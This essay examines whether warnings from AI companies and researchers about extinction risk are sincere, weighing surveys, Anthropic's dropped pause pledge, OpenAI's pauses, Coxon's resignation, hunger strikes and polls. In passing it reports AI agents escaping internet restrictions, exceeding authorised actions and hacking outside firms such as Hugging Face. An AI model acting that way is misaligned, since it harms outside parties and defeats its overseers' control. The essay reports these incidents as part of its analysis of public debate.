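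The previous survey by AI Impacts shows how uncertain such figures are. In 2023 the group questioned 2,778 researchers, and the share who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 15 percent of those invited replied. If worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey about AI's future, the true share is lower. Even if it were half as large, a fifth to a quarter of the field would still see a risk that high.

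A single figure for mostly academic researchers doesn't show that they are "just as worried" as company employees. But Alexander doesn't need that comparison. If the companies had invented the danger to raise their share prices, it would be strange for so many people without shares to believe in it. The researchers don't form their views fully independently, since they read the same papers and talk to each other, but they don't share the companies' main motive.

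Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. Alexander describes him as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left so he could speak about the danger. Bengio is a clearer example of an unaffiliated expert. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so having AI to sell evidently doesn't force people to predict extinction.

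The second point is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a debate about the risk from superintelligent machines, the written record of which runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and worried that competing organisations would neglect it in an arms race. That year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to OpenAI's executives. In a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Amodei's early concern is not evidence that other executives shared it.

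Amodei cannot have made up the danger to sell shares in Anthropic, because he warned of it before the company existed. But someone who sincerely believed a warning in 2013 can still profit from repeating it in 2026. Self-interest may affect when he repeats the warning, how he phrases it and which remedy he proposes.

It is more likely to have affected the reassuring half of his message than the warning. Apart from any effect on sales, a man whose fortune depends on building AI has nothing to gain from believing that it might kill him, and a great deal to gain from believing that a careful company can build it safely. Listeners should therefore discount his assurances of safety more heavily than his warnings of danger. Critics who suspect the warnings of being marketing usually discount the warnings more.

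Alexander is probably right that a plot would be bad business for the industry, because the warnings invite regulation and alarm customers. Tobacco and oil executives spent decades publicly playing down the danger of their products. But a policy that is bad for an industry can be good for one firm in it. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Promising this is a sensible way to get competitors to agree, but it also suits whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that company was Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market.

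### One careful company at the front

Someone can accept everything Alexander says and still think the companies are behaving badly. This charge is harder to answer because the critic accepts that the companies' fear is sincere and asks why they continue. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively. Someone convinced that the world needs him to win has a reason to keep going where a cynic might stop to avoid looking bad.

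Amodei's defence is that AI is safer with a careful company at the front than without one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so it will not go away if one company declines to build it.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how its builders train, test and release it.
3. A company that is both careful and commercially successful can get its competitors to copy its precautions, which he calls a "race to the top".
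4. Such a company therefore reduces the total risk, even though it builds the dangerous thing itself.

He says this works partly through hiring. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

If the argument is sound, Anthropic is no more inconsistent in building AI while warning about it than someone who flies to give a climate lecture. But Amodei admits to "a real tension". A leading company has the most influence on others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

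Whether a careful company makes the race safer depends partly on how it affects its competitors, as an invented example shows. Suppose five careless companies are racing, each is equally likely to be first, and each would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it were. If a careful company with only a 10 percent chance replaces one of them, the overall risk falls from 20 to 18 percent. If the careful company also speeds up the race, leaving everyone less time to test and raising each company's risk by 3 percentage points, the overall risk is 21 percent, higher than it was without the careful company. But if its example also leads the other four to adopt precautions that cut their risk by 5 percentage points each, the overall risk falls to 17 percent.

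Nobody has measured either effect, so honest people can disagree about whether the same company should exist. In notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak complains that an early statement of the company's views did not discuss incentives at all, although the company's founders, funders and staff would all face strong pressure to accelerate. In the example, whether the 3 points stay at 3 depends on that pressure.

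A careful leader also needs a long enough lead to pause for safety work. In the pseudonymous essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause to do safety research while its rivals catch up. CA23 expects the company's lead to be less than a month by then, and a pause that short would not accomplish much.

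### Changing the circumstances

Nate Soares (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who builds a threatening technology because others would build it less safely has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it. A company head who believes he is on a train he cannot stop should at least be shouting for the brakes. Soares does not claim to know whether building the technology for that reason is moral. He belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence since long before Anthropic existed.

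Soares objects in particular to a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and said that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately.

Amodei's evasion is hard to explain if talk of extinction is a sales pitch. An executive who thought such talk sold his product would have said yes to a television audience two months before a share sale. The evasion supports Soares's view that Amodei says less in public than his beliefs require. It could also mean that he thinks extinction is unlikely and does not want to put a number on it.

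People who would stop only if their rivals did should press for an agreement that binds everyone. Amodei partly meets this standard. In Part 2 he outlined a law with independent testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and argued that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

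Only the first of these reasons depends on competition. The other two would still apply if every rival agreed to pause. So Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, competition explains why Anthropic continues. Otherwise, Anthropic continues because Amodei thinks the gamble is worth taking, and the public is entitled to ask who gave him the right to take it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology at all.

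### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, listed nine things he thought were inconsistent with Anthropic's warnings. Zvi reproduces the list along with much of Amodei's reply. Four of the items concern speed: Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks.

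The other five concern promises and candour. Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop if it could not show that its models were safe. It wrote a weaker framework alongside its main safety policy. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retracted that claim. It said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also circulated the draft bill.

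Amodei said the items about speed were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the new policies as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. He then listed things that had lost the company money or friends in the past year. He pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each, and the last column below lists some possible ones.

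| What Anthropic did | What it cost, by Amodei's account | A possible selfish reason |
|---|---|---|
| Held back its Mythos models from general release from February to June | Probably much of a lead of several months | Avoiding blame for cyberattacks |
| Blocked requests that might help to make biological weapons | Annoyed biologists, and let rivals advertise looser filters | Avoiding blame for an attack |
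| Refused to sell to companies controlled from China | Significant short-term revenue | Favour in Washington |
| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with industry partners it depends on | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Backed SB 53, a California law on AI safety | Political danger when regulation was unpopular | Rules that rivals must obey too |

Zvi accepts that these acts came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic's hand.

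Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months is probably the most informative case. A company that cared only about revenue would have had some reason to wait for better safeguards, since it could be blamed for attacks, but four months is a long time to hold back the best product in a market where leads last months. A company that thought the danger was imaginary wouldn't have expected any attacks. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic believes its models can do serious damage in the wrong hands. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic believes AI could cause extinction, which would involve losing control of a system rather than criminals misusing it.

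Calvin and Amodei can both be right, because they use different standards. Amodei compares Anthropic with a company that cares only about profit, while Calvin compares it with what its own warnings seem to require. Forgoing several months of sales looks generous by Amodei's standard, but by Calvin's it has to be weighed against $500 billion of computing power.

These deals came before the call for a slowdown, but that also excuses them less than it seems to, because a company that changes its mind about speed in September can renegotiate, delay or redirect what it ordered in the spring. Anthropic's remark about second place is awkward because Amodei wrote in November that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without giving up its purpose.

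### The dropped pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy promising to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. It removed that promise in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained the change by saying that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The post also notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion in the month it withdrew it, but does not claim that the rise in value caused the withdrawal.

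Amodei argues that a pause by one careful company lets careless ones take the lead. A company that sincerely accepted this argument would drop the pledge, but so would an insincere one that didn't want to lose money by pausing. The decision alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere.

The way Anthropic dropped its promise is some evidence that it wanted more than a good reputation. It did its own safety assessments, so it could have kept the promise on paper and judged every new model safe enough, but it accepted the bad publicity instead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thanks the company for admitting that it was not going to keep its word, but insists that it broke promises that other people had relied on and made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later.

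It is hard to see what Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026 that excuses the original promise, since it already had competitors in 2023. Either it had not thought through what a pause would mean in a race, or it did not expect to face the choice. A pledge to stop requires almost no sacrifice until it is time to stop, so making the pledge did little to show that Anthropic would keep it. Nobody should treat the next unenforceable pledge as a guarantee.

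The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants the law to require of everybody. A company willing to stop only when others did would write its policy this way. Zvi replies that if those rules are necessary to keep the world safe, a company in the lead should already be trying hard to follow them.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August 2026. In September, after an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause most other work that let its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised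 to do.

These pauses were expensive, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's fears are only advertising, since a company doesn't usually promote a product by withdrawing it. But a company that didn't believe its own warnings of extinction might well have done the same, because OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix the fault. Its agents had broken into another firm, which exposes it to lawsuits and investigations, and customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions.

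The pauses do support the narrower claim that OpenAI's engineers could not reliably control their best models in the summer and autumn of 2026. The delay was also short. OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. The release was too soon if OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem, but outsiders cannot tell that from the date. A pause before any incident had embarrassed the company would have been better evidence of its beliefs.

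### The share sale

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Week's *Anthropic* describes the sale as the largest initial public offering in history, and says it raised $81 billion and left nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees millionaires.

The share sale is among the weakest evidence of Anthropic's insincerity, although critics say it revealed the company's true motives. A company that believes it must stay at the front to keep AI safe needs enormous sums for computers, so it would have as much reason to sell shares as one that wants to get rich. The sale matters more for its effects on the company. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, compares Anthropic with Facebook, which kept talking about its mission after its 2012 listing while finding new ways to keep people scrolling. Nearly everyone at Anthropic also now has a fortune tied to the company, so the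 staff's confidence in its strategy is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

Tech Trenches treats the timing of Amodei's essays as suspicious, writing that "the calendar keeps putting the fear and the fundraising in the same week." His September essay came out 10 days before a new model, and news of his second essay came 11 days after the listing. But Anthropic was so busy that autumn that such timing would have been hard to avoid. By the post's own dates, two model releases, the public filing and the listing all fell within the 80 days from the first essay to the second. Because 69 of those days were within 11 days of at least one of the four events, an essay published on a random date in that period would have had about an 86 percent chance of looking just as suspicious.

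Anthropic's warnings are better judged by what the company gave up. On 30 November it emerged that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

No outsider saw the original schedule, and an insincere company could have published the same essay. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches describes this as one fact spun for two audiences. Even so, the prospectus is more useful than the essay for judging sincerity, because a false statement to investors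 carries legal risk and because it presents the delay as bad for business. Tech Trenches is otherwise scornful, but accepts for the same reason that Anthropic did delay something.

The 14-day rule has no such support. It exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge which work qualifies, but Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone check or to publish a record of which jobs used the new model. An insincere company could announce the same rule and ignore it.

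## Do resignations, open letters and protests make warnings about AI more believable?

Almost everything a frontier AI company does affects its revenue, so its conduct seldom shows what its leaders believe. An individual's motives can be easier to judge, particularly if they give up money or a career. Since 2023 several researchers have left AI companies and warned about the technology. Others have given the same warning while still working at the companies, signed open letters or gone on hunger strike.

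A sacrifice of this kind can be a costly signal, but mostly of the speaker's sincerity. In the earlier worked example, a listener who had heard a warning put the chance of a real danger at 20.4 percent. If the speaker then makes a sacrifice that 20 percent of sincere speakers but only 1 percent of insincere ones would make, the listener's estimate rises to about 30 percent. No sacrifice could raise it above 31 percent, the estimate of a listener who was certain the speaker was sincere. If the speaker doesn't make the sacrifice, the estimate falls only to about 19 percent, because most sincere speakers wouldn't make it either.

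### Three researchers who left

| | Left | What was at stake | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | A salary, late in his career | Retirement at 75 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | About $2 million in shares | A quarrel with his employer |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Shares he had not yet received, of unknown value | Attention, or a new career in advocacy |

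Hinton probably gave up the least. He had worked at Google for a decade and said that his age was part of the reason he left. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, observes that the researchers who quit Google over safety had been there for years and presumably already owned their shares. People listen to Hinton mainly because he helped to invent the technology. Leaving Google does not make him more competent, but it does remove one reason to doubt his honesty.

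Kokotajlo risked more. According to Alexander, he refused to sign a clause forbidding him to criticise OpenAI, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it would not take shares back from people who didn't sign, but he did not know that when he refused. Someone who was just moving to a better job would have had no reason to stake $2 million on the right to criticise his old one. He might have refused because he thought OpenAI dishonest in general, but he went on to found a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

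Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Mills that employees must stay for six before they own any shares. He would therefore have received his first shares in early November, shortly before the company's listing. Alexander writes that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars. Mills gives no figure, so this is a guess, but a plausible one given what his former colleagues gained from the listing.

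Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, so he could profit if frightening talk makes AI look valuable. But he also said that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI models, and a ban would hurt OpenAI's shareholders.

Earlier, he had acted less like a man afraid of AI. For three years he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that a friend tried to talk him out of this work because it could be dangerous for the world, and that colleagues did not know him as especially vocal about safety. Coxon says he assumed that governments would slow development if they had to, and that models then improved much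 faster than he expected. If so, he changed his mind, and Aikin's example of the altar boy shows why conduct before a change of mind is poor evidence of insincerity.

### What an insider can report

Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he gave away no company secrets. In his view, he only said in public what AI researchers say to each other in private. He therefore told outsiders little that was new about how AI works, since other experts had already spoken about it, but he could report at first hand what his colleagues believed.

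NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes posts in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. This is useful testimony against the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch, because he had heard the private conversations and had just given up shares whose value a sales pitch would have raised.

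But he wrote in his own thread that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, so "the people building AI" cannot mean all of them. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, which someone inventing a scandal would probably have left out. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to do later, and about what he called "excessive paranoia" regarding OpenAI and China.

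International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he later told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that extent. He fears a system that improves itself faster than anyone can supervise it, and he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Giving up shares does not make that forecast more accurate.

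### The communications firm

In an opinion column for The Blaze, Wilcox (2026) wrote that Coxon's warning had looked spontaneous, but that a communications firm called DEY was seeking interviews for him the next day. The claim comes from Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. Neither Coxon nor the firm had responded to its questions. The claim is reasonably well supported, though it rests on one publication and two unnamed sources.

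On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and Coxon answered, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that he told the Washington Post he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He acknowledged, however, that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread it.

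The email is consistent with what he told the Post, because it dates from the day after the announcement. It is harder to reconcile with what he told Baier, whose question was not limited in time. If Coxon knew that the firm was booking interviews for him that day, his answer to Baier was at best misleading. RedState also reports that the firm had arranged interviews for Nate Soares to coincide with the announcement, which would mean that someone at the firm knew about it in advance. That fits Coxon's account in the Hindustan Times profile, in which he decided alone to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

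Using a publicist is not evidence of insincerity, since a man who thinks AI may kill everyone has as much reason to want a large audience as one who only wants to be famous. The denial matters more, because it gives listeners a reason to doubt his word on other things. But little of the warning now depends on his word. A senior colleague publicly confirmed what he had said about beliefs inside Anthropic, and Asianet Newsable notes that the investigation did not challenge his claims about the risk.

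Some supporters of faster AI development go further and see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to win rules that favour the biggest companies. That theory fits poorly with what he said, since he accused two of those companies of irresponsibility and suggested banning their main activity. The firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of talk about AI and extinction.

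### People who stayed

Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), backed Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought the risk from present models was low and that Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

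Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw the statement, made weeks before the share sale, as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Marketing might explain the part about killing all humans, but not why the head of the relevant team would tell future investors that the company had no plan. People seldom invent facts that embarrass their employer, so that admission deserves more weight than the same criticism from a competitor.

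Hubinger and Coxon largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Their choices are better evidence of what each thought he could achieve than of how afraid he was, because the same belief could reasonably lead people in different jobs to different decisions. Coxon was making models more capable, so if he was hard to replace, his leaving slowed the work he feared. Hubinger works on keeping models under control, and his leaving might slow that work instead.

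The main arguments for staying at frontier AI companies concern who would fill the posts and what insiders can do. If worried people refuse to work there, the companies will hire people who worry less. Someone inside can also object before a model comes out, see evidence that outsiders cannot, and report it, as Hubinger did.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, where he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might go. He also wrote reports there on AI systems that seek power or deceive the people training them. He published those reports before he worked at Anthropic, so his salary there cannot explain the views in them. Anyone who suspects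 that the job has since changed his mind can compare the reports with his later writing.

Carlsmith recalls that his team wanted to explain its views so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust its staff could still follow them and either agree or show where they went wrong. With that aim, the writer's choice of employer matters much less. His announcement is different because it concerns his own intentions. He says he spoke only for himself but showed the text to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. A reader can allow for that review, but not for anything he may have decided to leave out.

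Employees can also issue warnings together, as some at AI companies did in July 2026 by signing an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing is weaker evidence of sincerity than resigning, because it takes much less sacrifice and an employer can punish one critic more easily than a crowd. Each extra signature also adds less evidence than an independent warning, since signers have often talked to each other first. In the signers' favour, the letter came out two months before Dario Amodei's essay of nearly the same name, so they were not just following his lead.

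One argument against staying is that people can't easily tell whether they believe their safety work justifies the job or are only telling themselves so, since they get the same salary and shares either way. Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos stayed out of curiosity or concern for their careers as well as for better reasons. Respected safety researchers may also make a company look more careful than it is, which helps it recruit and raise money. Coxon asked those who remain whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

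Resignations can also distort the evidence about what experts believe. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers think the danger is grave, and 30 of those 40 resign. The share of worried researchers at the company falls from 40 percent to 14 percent (10 out of 70), although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who surveyed only current staff would conclude that the experts had become less worried. Surveys of expert opinion therefore need to include former employees as well as current ones.

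Joe Benton, who had been on the British mathematics team with Coxon as a teenager, quit Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems independently. He then wrote that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". He gave up some access by leaving, but a safety researcher who moves to an outside evaluator can do much the same work for an employer that doesn't sell AI.

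### A signature and a hunger strike

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for every AI laboratory to pause the training of its most powerful systems for at least six months. Earlier that month he had set up his own AI company, xAI, which he announced in July. Its chatbot, Grok, now competes with the systems the letter was about.

Musk's signature on the letter calling for a pause is very weak evidence, even though he had been warning about AI for years and probably meant it. He risked nothing by signing, and a pause would have given his new company time to catch up with rivals that already had powerful models. Once nobody had paused, he could argue, as Amodei does for Anthropic, that it was safer to compete than to leave the field to others. That may be a good argument, but someone who had only wanted his rivals to stop would also make it. Yoshua Bengio signed too, and he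 had no new company to build, so readers who distrusted Musk could have disregarded his signature without dismissing the letter.

For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults about Elon Musk in the spring of 2026 and recorded their spoken answers. The firm quoted his claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. The warning resonated with many respondents, but most did not trust him to manage the danger. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building what he warned about.

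The hunger strikers had much more to lose. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating for about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Two other men, Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, began a shorter strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted the company's chief executive to promise to stop developing frontier models if the other large companies did too, which is what someone who saw the race as a collective action problem would ask for.

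A month-long hunger strike is about as strong a signal of sincerity as a lawful protest can give. Some people might do it for attention, but there are easier ways to get that. But few people doubted that AI protesters were sincere. The usual doubt is whether they are right, and a hunger strike by someone who learned about AI from published research adds no evidence to that research. Hinton gave up much less, but his opinion is better evidence of the danger because he knows more.

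### "If you really believed it, you would do something drastic"

Critics sometimes say that none of this is enough. If these people really thought AI might kill everybody, the argument goes, they would do something far more extreme, perhaps even violent. In full it runs:

1. Anyone who believed that AI would probably kill everyone would do anything to stop it, including attacking the people who build it.
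2. The advocates do not attack anybody.
3. Therefore, they do not believe it.

The first premise is false, because a person can fear a catastrophe and still refuse on principle to hurt anyone. Advocates reply that violence would be wrong and would not reduce the danger. Most people think they may not injure others just because they expect some good to come of it. Believing in a catastrophe does not cancel that rule, especially when worried experts give odds as far apart as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, cited by Axios, and Kokotajlo's 80 percent.

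Violence would also fail to stop the development of advanced AI, because companies in several countries are building it and thousands of people know how. An attack on one company would leave the others working, probably in greater secrecy. It would also turn the public against everyone who had warned about AI, and make it harder for rival companies and governments to trust each other enough to agree on a slowdown.

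High stakes magnify mistakes as much as successes. This is a problem for a critic who argues that, with everyone's life at stake, even a tiny chance of success would justify the attempt. With 8.3 billion people alive, an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight lives on average, and an act that raised it by the same amount would lead to about eight more deaths. The size of the danger is therefore a reason to look hard for something that works, but it doesn't make a harmful act effective.

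People with extreme beliefs about AI can have ordinary methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI built with anything like present techniques to kill everyone. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, he proposed an international ban that governments would enforce, if necessary by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. The proposal is drastic, but the force would be used by states acting under an agreement, not by private citizens. Rotblat feared that nuclear weapons could end civilisation. After he left Los Alamos, he spent decades bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and shared a Nobel Peace Prize for it. He never sabotaged a missile, but that does not mean he wasn't very frightened.

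An attack would not satisfy the people who ask for drastic proof of sincerity either. They would call the attacker a fanatic, with good reason, and trust the warning less. Advocates fail this test whether they stay peaceful or turn violent, so it can't show what they believe.

The demand is fair when it concerns lawful acts that might help. One can reasonably ask whether a well-paid researcher who expects a catastrophe gives any money to prevent one, or supports a law that would bind his own employer. One can also ask executives to be as frank in public as they are in private. If Coxon is right that many of them tone down their fears for journalists, they are failing to do something easy.

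By this milder standard, the public does worse than the researchers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. Of the respondents, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all respondents, left AI off their list.

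Naming an issue to a pollster takes no money or courage, so weakness of will cannot explain this gap. Some voters may have answered a question they had never thought about. Others may hold the belief in the divided way that Eric Schwitzgebel describes, or think there is nothing a politician could do. Whatever the reasons, people with no product to sell commonly show a gap between what they say they believe and what they do.

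### Whom the public believes

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of Americans polled thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after Amodei called for a slowdown.

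People can think someone is sincere and still not trust him. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 24 percent of Americans had "a lot" of trust or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had "not so much", and 45 percent had none. If the two polls reached similar people, at least a quarter of Americans think the executives mean what they say but do not trust them. Yet 73 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

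A listener can sensibly believe that Amodei is frightened and still not want him to decide how much risk everyone should run. The rest of the polling is consistent with this. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

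Public support for particular AI policies depends heavily on the choices a poll offers. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans favoured slowing AI down but not stopping it. An advocate who quotes only the Public First poll will overstate public support for a pause.

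None of these polls shows that Coxon's resignation changed anyone's mind, because all of them took place after it. Where the pollsters had asked the same question before, opinion had moved little. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, a change that could be due to chance, given the sample sizes. Quinnipiac's figures on whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life were close to its March figures.

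Coxon's resignation did attract attention. His post had more than 170 million views by late September, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited him when inviting other senators to a briefing on the dangers of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 69 percent of people said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon's post, so a poll cannot separate the effect of his resignation from that of everything else people had heard.

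An experiment could test whether resigning makes a warning about AI more believable. Researchers would give randomly assigned groups the same warning, attributed to a chief executive, an employee who stays, or a former employee who gave up shares. They would then ask separately whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker is competent, and how likely the danger is. The solar panel experiments by Kraft-Todd and colleagues suggest that a visible sacrifice would mainly make the speaker seem more sincere. The answers about likelihood would show whether giving up the shares also made the danger more believable.

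## How can an imperfect advocate give a credible warning?

Few people can give up millions of dollars to prove they are sincere. Most advocates still fly or work for an AI company when they ask the public to believe them. They can try to appear more sincere, or they can present the warning so that their sincerity matters less. The second approach is usually better because it also works on listeners who have already decided that the advocate is a fraud.

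### Reform, admission and example

An advocate can reform before speaking. In the survey by Attari and colleagues, even partial reform restored a researcher's credibility, but it is hard to know how much reform is enough. In Behavioral Scientist, Attari calls her own advice to conserve energy incomplete because a person could always do more, so an advocate who waits until nobody can find fault with her will never give the warning.

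Reform is harder for a frontier AI company than for a climate researcher, who can move to a smaller house and go on studying the climate. A company that reforms completely no longer builds frontier AI, and so loses the influence it says it needs. It can still reform partly, which matters to the extent that it reduces the danger. Anthropic's six-week delay in training may be a minor reform, closer to the researcher changing light bulbs than moving to a smaller house. Employees can reform more easily, since someone who makes models more capable can move to safety work without leaving the field.

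Admitting the fault is easier than correcting it. Attari wishes she had answered an audience member's challenge with the advice to "do what you can and talk about what you are doing". She thinks this could head off criticism, though she has not tested it. The experiments on hypocrites who admit their fault suggest that admission improves people's view of an advocate's character more than her authority as an adviser.

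An advocate's explanation for not living up to their own warning helps more if listeners can check it. If a campaigner says "I fly because my audiences are abroad", listeners can ask whether she also flies on holiday. An AI executive could say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is and what would make him stop developing AI. If he only repeats every year that his position is uncomfortable, people will get used to hearing it.

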